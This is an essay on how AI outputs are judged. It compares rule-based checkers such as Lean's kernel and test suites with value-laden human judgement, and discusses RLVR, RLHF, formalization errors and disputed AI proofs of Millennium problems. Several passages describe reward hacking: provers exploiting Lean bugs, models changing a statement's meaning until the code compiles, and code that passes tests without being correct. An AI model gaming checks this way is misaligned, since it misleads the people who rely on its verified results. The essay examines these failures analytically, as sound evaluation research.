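# Mechanically checkable and value-laden criteria for judging novel AI outputs

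## Two kinds of success criterion and the argument for optimism

AI systems now write new proofs, computer programs, medical advice and policy proposals, and somebody has to decide which are good. A computer can judge some of this work by following fixed rules. The rest succeeds if it makes people's lives better or gets them fair treatment, which no program can determine from the output alone. People who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, disagree about how far the easy cases justify optimism about the hard ones.

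Suppose an AI system states that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this in seconds by multiplying, whether the system found the factors by trying one prime after another until it reached 83 or by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7². Now suppose the same system proposes a new plan for the care of an ageing parent, covering which of her children does what, how many hours of paid help to buy, and when she should leave her house. A pharmacist can check the medicines and an accountant can check the budget. But whether the plan is good depends on how much of her independence is worth giving up for safety, what her children owe her, and how several years of her life turn out, which she cannot relive under a different plan.

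### Checkers, specifications and what they miss

The factorization and the care plan are both *artifacts*, things that an AI system produces and someone must judge. A *criterion* is the standard by which an artifact counts as a success. A criterion is *mechanically checkable* if a fixed procedure can apply it to any artifact of the right form and give the same verdict whoever runs it. It is *value-laden* if nobody can state or apply it without judging what is good for people or fair between them. The *evaluator* is whatever gives the verdict. It can be a person, a model that imitates people's judgements, or a *checker*, the procedure that applies a mechanically checkable criterion.

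A checker takes two inputs, the artifact and a *specification*, which is the exact statement of what the artifact must satisfy. As a function:

V(specification, artifact) = accept or reject

In the example, the specification is "two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051", the artifact is the pair (83, 97), and V multiplies the two numbers and compares the product with 8,051. V is *sound* if everything it accepts meets the specification. A version that compared only the last digit would be unsound, since it would accept (13, 17), whose product is 221. Soundness rules out only false acceptances, so a sound checker may still reject artifacts that meet the specification.

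V may also accept something useless. If the specification left out the words "both greater than 1", V would correctly accept the pair (1, 8,051), though nobody who asked for factors wanted it. This is a *specification gap*, a difference between what the specification says and what the people concerned wanted. Improving V will not close the gap, because V receives only the specification. Alperen Keles makes a similar point about software in a blog post on verification, arguing that the machine checks the facts but a person chose which facts to check, and that two people are unlikely to write the same tests for the same system.

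The thing that matters is often hard to measure, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, the family might count the mother's falls. The count is a reasonable warning sign, but a plan that kept her in bed all day would score very well on it.

A criterion can be both mechanically checkable and value-laden, or neither. The factorization is only checkable and the care plan only value-laden, but some criteria are both. Suppose the mother dies and leaves 90,000 dollars to three children, who agree that the smallest share should be as large as possible. A spreadsheet can check any proposed division against this criterion, and only 30,000 dollars each will pass. The criterion is still value-laden, because the daughter who gave up her job to do the caring may well think equal shares unfair, and arithmetic cannot settle whether she is right. Other criteria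 have neither property. The true explanation of why a Bronze Age city emptied does not depend on what is good for anyone, but no fixed procedure can identify it, and archaeologists are still weighing the evidence.

### Training on a verdict

Evaluators' judgments can be used to train a model as well as to sort its finished work. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, developers let the model produce outputs, assign each one a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. What the model learns in this stage depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

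In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from a checker. *CPMobius* (2026), a paper on training models to reason without outside data, defines the reward for an output y in the usual way, as r(y) = verify(y), which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The checker can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with one on file, or run tests on a program. Where there is no answer on file, some researchers sample many answers from the model and reward agreement with the majority. This is still a mechanical check, but it measures consensus rather than truth. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which training with an unsound checker raises the reward while correctness falls. It also shows that what developers can observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the errors that the checker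 accepts. The paper's correction needs extra information from audits of whether answers are in fact correct.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) relies on human preferences instead, usually through a *reward model*, a second model trained on those preferences to score the first model's outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence. The model first learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, because picking the better of two replies is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The preferred reply names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may have changed, while the other just names Jacob Zuma. The reward model turns such choices into scores on the assumption that a person prefers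 answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a model that drifts far may exploit flaws in the reward model without getting any better.

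Only differences between scores matter in that formula, so adding ten to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank the answers to a prompt, but it has no built-in threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, which V supplies.

Labs use both checkers and reward models, and tend to prefer a checker where they can get one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this sort of training, gives the reasons. A checker costs almost nothing to run, returns the same score every time, and is unaffected by flattery, whereas a reward model is an approximation with errors that the model in training can exploit. The book recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible, but accepts that most open-ended helpfulness is hard to verify and that reward models are worth using there.

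### Karpathy and Wei on verifiable tasks

Andrej Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* builds a general forecast on the same preference. Karpathy says that in the 1980s the best clue to whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down the rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that the best clue now is whether a program can check the result, because then a neural network can practise. The practice environment has to be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (a great many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). The care plan meets none of these conditions. Where practice is impossible, Karpathy thinks ability has to come from imitation, or from generalization with "fingers crossed".

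Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code, and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A company can measure viewing time accurately and train a system to increase it, but viewing time is probably a poor proxy for whether the viewers had a good evening.

A month later, Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) described RLVR as a major new stage of training. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy adds that RLVR produced so much capability for the money that labs used computing power for it that they had meant for the initial training on text. Karpathy thought most of that year's progress came from these longer runs of reinforcement learning.

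The expected unevenness did appear. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, from April 2026, reports Karpathy's contrast between OpenAI's best paid coding model, which could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, and its free voice assistant, which fumbled silly questions. Some of that contrast exists because the free product runs on an older model. What labs choose to put into training also matters, alongside verifiability. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a talk in which Karpathy says users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". The evidence there is the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which resulted from OpenAI's choice of training material.

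Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the difference in effort between solving a problem and checking a solution. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out. Other ideas take far more effort to check than to propose. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for a program.

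Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- a computer can check many at once
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely
- the check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them

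Value-laden tasks tend to fail the first item on this list, and proxies have trouble with the fourth. As evidence for the law, Wei notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. Wei also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This somewhat weakens the record as evidence for the law, because researchers mostly measured progress on tasks where the law predicts success.

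Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, checks them and keeps improving the ones that score well. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. Researchers could set this problem without knowing the best answer because they needed only a way to measure each attempt.

### Distribution shift

A system that does well on the cases it learned from can fail on others. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system or judge learned from or was tested on and the cases it now has to handle. *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a network that learns to recognize forks from examples with three to five tines and is then shown a fork with two or six. The material, shape and lighting are all familiar, but the number of tines, which matters, is outside the range the network was trained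 on, so it may well get the answer wrong.

It is much harder to say what counts as familiar for a language model. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* had been asking researchers for a couple of years how to tell which texts lie inside a model's distribution, and had found no good way to think about it. Human judges also face shifts from familiar to unfamiliar cases. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith describes how people become less sure of a concept as they extend it from everyday cases to strange ones. Carlsmith finds it plausible that in many such cases there is no objectively correct way to extend the concept.

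A common fear about advanced AI is that its abilities will carry over far beyond its training and its alignment will carry over less well. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects some team to build such a system eventually. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a superintelligence choosing among plans, most of which involve concepts no human has. If AI develops this way, every new kind of output seems to take the system further from the cases in which people have seen it behave well.

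### The argument for optimism

The optimistic reply separates the novelty of what a model produces from the novelty of the standard that someone applies to it. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A capable model's outputs may be new while the criterion for judging them is familiar.
2. An evaluator who is competent with that criterion judges new artifacts reliably.
3. The evaluator therefore rejects bad artifacts, or training on the evaluator's verdicts makes the model stop producing them.
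4. So novelty in a model's outputs is not in itself a dangerous distribution shift.

This layout is a reconstruction. The writers below defend parts of it, and some of them would probably want to reword the rest.

Mathematics is the clearest example of new work judged by an old criterion. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), imagines a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing mathematics they didn't know before. Byrnes uses the story to explain how people learn without new data, not to argue for optimism. But it fits the first premise well, because the standard for a valid proof stays the same whatever theorems they prove. The multiplication checker is an even simpler example, since it has no training examples to stray from and checks 83 × 97 the same way it would check a pair of numbers nobody has ever written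 down.

For evaluators that have to learn, the closest thing to the second premise is in Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). It argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and that the ability to judge therefore generalizes further and more robustly. Millidge observes that reward models work even though they are often only a small component on top of the main model. People write about their values constantly, so a language model learns to understand them well with little extra effort. In theoretical computer science, verifying a proof is generally much easier than finding one. Small children know when things are not going the way they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. An evaluator in doubt can also assume the worst, which is a workable policy for judging but a bad one for acting.

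Beren cautions that the argument leaves open whose values the AI should have, and that a reward model may have weak points. A more powerful model could find them if developers let it optimize directly against the reward model without restraint.

Matthew Barnett made a narrower claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in its answers about as well as an average person. He argued that developers could then ask its successors such questions and use the answers as an adequate statement of human values. Barnett said explicitly that his claim was about the model's answers, and that getting an AI to care about them was a separate problem.

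Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that, as a general principle, "evaluation is easier than generation". Leike starts with formal problems, where most computer scientists believe there is a large class of puzzles whose solutions are easier to check than to find, and then gives examples from sport, smartphones, hiring and academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, but separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept one. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on 62.5% of them. Leike also lists exceptions. Buyers of food supplements cannot tell what is in the bottle, and many poor products are sold. An artifact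 may be far harder to judge if its maker is trying to deceive the evaluator, and so may a program that nobody dares to run before reading it.

RLVR and RLHF are meant to turn good judgement into good behaviour, the step described in the third premise. A verdict can be used to block a single artifact, or as a reward that changes what the model does next. In 2022, Leike proposed extending this to increasingly hard tasks by giving human evaluators AI assistants, so that people could keep producing reliable verdicts, and therefore training signals, for work they could not judge alone. By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever, largely because simple interventions had worked so well on current models. But he reported little progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks" after a good part of a year's research, and he pointed out that people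 can still read and understand what today's models produce.

None of these writers states the conclusion exactly as it appears above. Beren makes the broader claim that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities do. The fourth step claims only that being new does not "in itself" make an artifact dangerous. A new artifact may still be dangerous because the criterion was wrong, because the evaluator could not apply it, or because someone misused a good program.

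## AI-generated proofs checked by Lean

The argument for optimism is most likely to hold in mathematics, where a program can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. The program is usually Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* that dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy for a bottleneck of trust, since no mathematician can personally verify every result. AI systems worsen the bottleneck because they produce proofs much faster than people can read them.

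### How Lean accepts a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 5 has the type "natural number". The statement "5 is odd" is itself a type, whose members are the proofs of that statement, and a false statement is a type with no members. Proving a statement, such as the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, means writing an expression, called a *term*, that has the statement as its type.

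Lean's users define "n is odd" to mean that there is a number k with n = 2k + 1. A proof that 5 is odd is therefore a pair, made up of the number 2 and a proof that 5 = 2 × 2 + 1. The theorem "if n is odd, then n² is odd" is a type of function, one that takes any proof that n is odd and returns a proof that n² is odd. To write such a function, you take the k from the pair and return 2k² + 2k, together with the algebra that justifies it:

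(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

Given 5 and its k of 2, the function returns 12, and 25 is indeed 2 × 12 + 1.

The *kernel* is the part of Lean that checks whether a term has the type its author gave it. It checks each part of the term against a fixed list of rules. One rule is that a function that expects a term of type A can be applied only to a term of type A. In the earlier notation for checkers, the statement is the specification, the term is the artifact and the kernel is V.

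People and AI systems usually write *tactics* rather than whole terms. Tactics are commands such as "simplify this" or "do the algebra", and other parts of Lean turn them into a term. Those parts are large and have bugs, but the small kernel checks the finished term, so a faulty tactic normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the talk *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and have it checked independently.

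None of the kernel's rules depends on who found a proof, how long it is or whether it resembles earlier ones. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof that takes a bizarre detour through another field as to the one about odd numbers. Like the multiplication checker, it was not trained on examples, so the usual kind of distribution shift cannot arise. If the kernel is sound, the first two steps of the argument for optimism hold about as well here as they could anywhere.

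### What users of Lean still have to trust

A Lean proof can rest on *axioms*, statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One allows a choice of an element from any nonempty collection, one treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and one covers the objects formed by treating related things as the same. Anyone can add further axioms, including the theorem they hope to prove. The placeholder *sorry* can stand in for any missing step and lets Lean check the rest of the file. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on *sorry*.

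*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a large collection of problems stated in Lean by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. A solution counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. The project also runs separate tools to catch solutions that change a statement's meaning by redefining a symbol locally.

The rule forbids a shortcut called native_decide, and a bug from 2026 shows why. With native_decide, Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as true, so the user has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found while testing an AI tool for code review. When Lean's function for slicing text was given an extremely distant position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave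 the whole text. Together the two results prove that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Trail of Bits used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug was outside the kernel, and "#print axioms" showed that the proof also depended on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Another bug had already produced false successes that nobody staged. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that versions of Lean before 4.20.0 could show success for a proof that had never passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The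 kernel still treats odd proofs and ordinary ones alike, but a model trained against Lean will probably try unusual parts of the software that mathematicians never use. These bugs can be fixed, though, and checking proofs with independent kernels makes it harder for a false proof to be accepted everywhere because of the same bug.

Definitions are the last thing a reader has to trust, and they cause more trouble. In mathematics, the specification gap arises here, between the formal statement the kernel receives and the English sentence that statement is supposed to express.

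### Formal statements that mean something else

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the extreme value theorem from first-year analysis as an example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Here are three ways to put the theorem into Lean, written out in words. In each, K is a compact set of real numbers and f is a function continuous on K.

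- A: If K is nonempty, there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- B: There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- C: If K is nonempty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed statements. Version A is the theorem. Version B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Version C swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", so x may depend on y. It is trivially true because x can be y itself, and it has nothing to do with maxima.

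B is less harmful than C because nobody can prove B, so the mistake is likely to show up when a prover fails or finds the counterexample. A prover will find a one-line proof of C, and the kernel will correctly accept it. The English sentence also omits "nonempty", so B is the more literal translation. A is better only because mathematicians know what the sentence leaves unstated.

Some traps come from Lean itself. A function in Lean has to return a value of the right type for every input, and subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) can't return a negative number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Similarly, 2/0 = 0 and the square root of −1 is 0. These conventions are harmless to anyone who remembers them, but they can make a statement that looks true false in Lean. For example, "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" is false because the left side is 1 when n = 0.

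A similar problem arises with matrices. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. If the exercise is translated into Lean using this definition, the statement becomes false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Compilation* that an AI system had translated the exercise this way. Three human reviewers, who could not see each other's marks, gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness.

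### How often statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics, and they sort these errors by origin.

| Where the error arose | Type | What went wrong | Number corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Misplaced brackets or similar slips changed the meaning | 9 (3%) |
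| Translation | Semantic | The translator overlooked how Lean represents something, such as natural numbers starting at 0 | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | A wrong quantifier, or a missing condition that the source had stated | 140 (48%) |
| Incomplete source | Implicit convention | The source left out something that experts assume | 23 (8%) |
| Faulty source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 (5%) |
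| Faulty source | Mathematical | The source contained a real mathematical mistake | 1 (0.3%) |

Version C of the extreme value theorem would fall under misrepresentation, version B under implicit conventions, and the subtraction trap under semantic errors. About 87% of the corrected errors arose because the person or AI system writing the Lean code mistranslated a clear source.

The 291 errors are those that people happened to find and fix, so they don't give an error rate. To estimate one, the maintainers checked a fixed set of 100 statements of solved problems and simpler supporting facts. They found 14 that were unfaithful, which they treat as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 still posed a valid problem at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. An error rate of 14% seems rather high to me, given that every contribution must pass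 review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, but most of those errors would not have allowed a false success.

Running AI provers on the statements exposes many of these errors. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the whole collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement, and people who inspect the results mostly find mistakes in the statements. Another AI prover, Aristotle, proved the collection's version of Erdős Problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it succeeded because that version was weaker than Paul Erdős had intended, which nobody noticed until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures*, however, mentions only an unintended extra condition, which the proof did not use.

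Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI systems mistranslate mathematical statements into Lean. They gave eight systems 227 statements from four university textbooks to translate but not prove. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well-formed, and if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. The highest acceptance rate came from an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search the library, request drafts and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were acceptable for only 57.7%.

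The judges were also models, so people checked their verdicts. Three reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. A majority of the reviewers found a real error in 54 of them, or 23.8% of all the statements, and considered the other 13 faithful. An expert also checked a random sample of 70 accepted translations and approved 67. The judges were therefore somewhat too strict, but most of the gap between the translations that compiled and those the judges accepted was due to real errors.

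Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback almost tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled but that the judges rejected from 9 to 76. Compiling is a proxy for a correct translation, and a system that keeps revising until its code compiles will sometimes change the meaning.

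Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools and one attempt each, produced code that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections more closely. They attributed only 4 to the translation and most of the rest to the judge's mistakes or defects in the textbook statements, though some of the translations Opus reviewed were its own. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the new models' overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

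This reversal follows from simple arithmetic. Let e be the share of a system's compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose f and m are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, 8% of the rejections are real errors. So the same judge that is useful for a weak system mostly raises false alarms about a strong one.

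Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for errors in five benchmarks that researchers use to score provers. They checked about 10,000 problems across 13 released variants for hazards such as subtraction that could be cut off at zero. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the software could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample. Neither number is a defect rate, because many variants are copies of one another and a warning may be harmless. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the certified faults, largely because its files introduced axioms that a solver could simply cite.

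Such faults can raise or lower scores. The researchers picked 20 problems that were impossible as written and gave them to two provers, which solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak can raise scores, and pass rates on the benchmark ProofNet fell when people repaired such statements.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

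The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that it can. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. The official problem allows such a force and lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI's system proved two, C and D. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean all but guarantees that the proof is correct.

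The specification was unusually good because people with no stake in this particular proof had written it before the proof existed. OpenAI used the formal statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only details such as notation and imports. The collection had also supplied specifications for other AI-era results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials.

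OpenAI also published a paper with the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because its proof adds up a different series and needs five more. The paper and the code also use different methods to bound the effect of pressure, and they arrive at different bounds. The code's bound contains an extra quantity, and there is no simple way to recover the paper's bound from it.

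Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no assurance about the written proof, though they accept that it shows the theorem to be true and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI had described the code as a formalization of the paper's "results", which is a fair description of the main theorem but not of that lemma.

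A small experiment by the same team shows how this happens. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system in this position revises its code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only that the code proves the theorem, so a system given a wrong argument can succeed only by replacing it.

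Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in all possible mathematical prose, and that this task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no program can always solve. In this case, ChatGPT described each of the two mismatches after about three minutes, though the researchers found confirming them by hand slow and delicate.

### The Yang–Mills existence proof

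Another Millennium problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework under much of particle physics. A full solution must show that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence, which it described as part of the prize problem, and said that the Lean version was complete. It gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. The Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

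The committee later published the Lean code with a validation and an assessment that affirmed the result. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected that OpenAI had proved the wrong kind of existence. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence by *compactness* unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. In a compactness argument, one builds a series of approximations and shows that some of them must approach a limit. But one may learn little about that limit, which could be a theory in which particles never interact. Woit says that OpenAI used this kind of argument without proving anything comparable to a mass gap, so he calls the claim to have solved the existence part extremely misleading.

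Woit's objection would stand even if the code had no errors. The kernel can confirm that a certain limit exists, but people have to decide whether that is what Jaffe and Witten meant by the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe is on the committee, which gives its assessment some weight. Still, the exclusion is clearly worded, and if Woit has described the theorem correctly, the theorem does not meet the official requirement, however valuable it may be to physicists. The formal statement for Navier–Stokes was public before the proof, whereas the argument about what would count for Yang–Mills came afterwards.

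### The 722 manuscripts

Earlier in October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. About 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

A wrong sign in a proof is the kind of error Lean's kernel catches, if the step is in the code. A manuscript without code has not had this check. The Navier–Stokes case suggests how an error might survive in a manuscript with code. The prose could contain the wrong sign while the code proved the theorem by a sound route, or the sign could be wrong in the formal statement. Readers need to know which of the manuscript's claims the code covers, and they can't tell this from the phrase "checked in Lean" alone.

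### Importance and understanding

Even a faithful statement with a flawless proof may be of no interest. Many problems, such as "What is the smallest number with this property?", require an answer as well as a proof. In *Formal Conjectures*, solvers fill in the answer separately, and according to its documentation, Lean cannot check whether that answer is mathematically meaningful. A solver could answer "the smallest number with this property" and give a proof that the kernel accepts. This answer is obviously useless, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes all such answers and keeps every good one. Judging whether a theorem matters is harder still, because that depends on which questions mathematicians care about and what they hope to do next.

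Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. In the Simons Foundation's article, de Moura compares a mathematician using Lean to a program manager who designs a project while people around the world fill in the gaps. That mathematician understands the design before the code is finished, but AI systems can produce the code without such a person. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits mentions, has 13 million lines, and reading one line a second without sleeping would take about five months. The proof's length matters less in this case because Andrew Wiles had already given a proof that mathematicians could study.

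For Navier–Stokes, mathematicians had no earlier human proof to rely on. When they met at the Royal Society in London at the end of October, many complained of AI papers that people could barely follow, and Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said the labs were doing only one part of the job. By then, mathematicians had spent seven weeks trying to follow OpenAI's solution. Most would start with the paper, since it is written for people, but the kernel had checked the Lean version instead.

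## AI-written programs judged by tests and scores

Most programmers write a *test suite*, a collection of inputs with a check on what the program does for each one, and rely on the program if it passes. Few prove that their code is correct. AI labs also judge their models' programs with test suites, and in RLVR the tests often determine the reward. A test suite covers only the cases that somebody included, whereas a proof checked by the Lean kernel covers every case.

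### What a test suite can establish

A test of a program that should sort a list of numbers might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. There are 100¹⁰ possible lists of ten whole numbers between 1 and 100, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

A few thousand tests can still be good evidence that a program rarely fails. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in a thousand therefore has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. This calculation assumes that users will supply the same kind of inputs as the testers did, and that nobody fitted the program to those tests. A program that stores the answers to the 3,000 tests and returns nonsense for every other input would pass them all.

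Writing out the right answer for every test is slow, so testers often check a property of the output instead. For sorting, the obvious property is that the output is in order, with each number at least as large as the one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list passes this check on every input, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. More tests of the same property would not reveal the error, and neither would a Lean proof that the output is always in order.

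The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing exactly as often in one as in the other. A looser requirement, such as "the output contains every number in the input and no others", excludes the empty list but still allows a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

Together, the two conditions allow only one output for any list of numbers, which makes sorting an unusually easy case. But they leave out things a user would care about, such as speed. A program that tries arrangements one by one until it finds one in order would meet both conditions, but it might have to try 2.4 billion billion arrangements to sort twenty different numbers.

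### What maintainers accept

In open-source software, *maintainers* look after a project and decide which changes to *merge*, or add to the official code. Their decisions are an independent standard to compare with test results. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 problem reports from such projects. A model receives a report and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the problem without breaking features that worked before.

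METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

That figure already allows for inconsistency among maintainers. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted counts as 50%. On average, models' test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

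Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. The maintainers said that others did not fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could in principle catch. The main advance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

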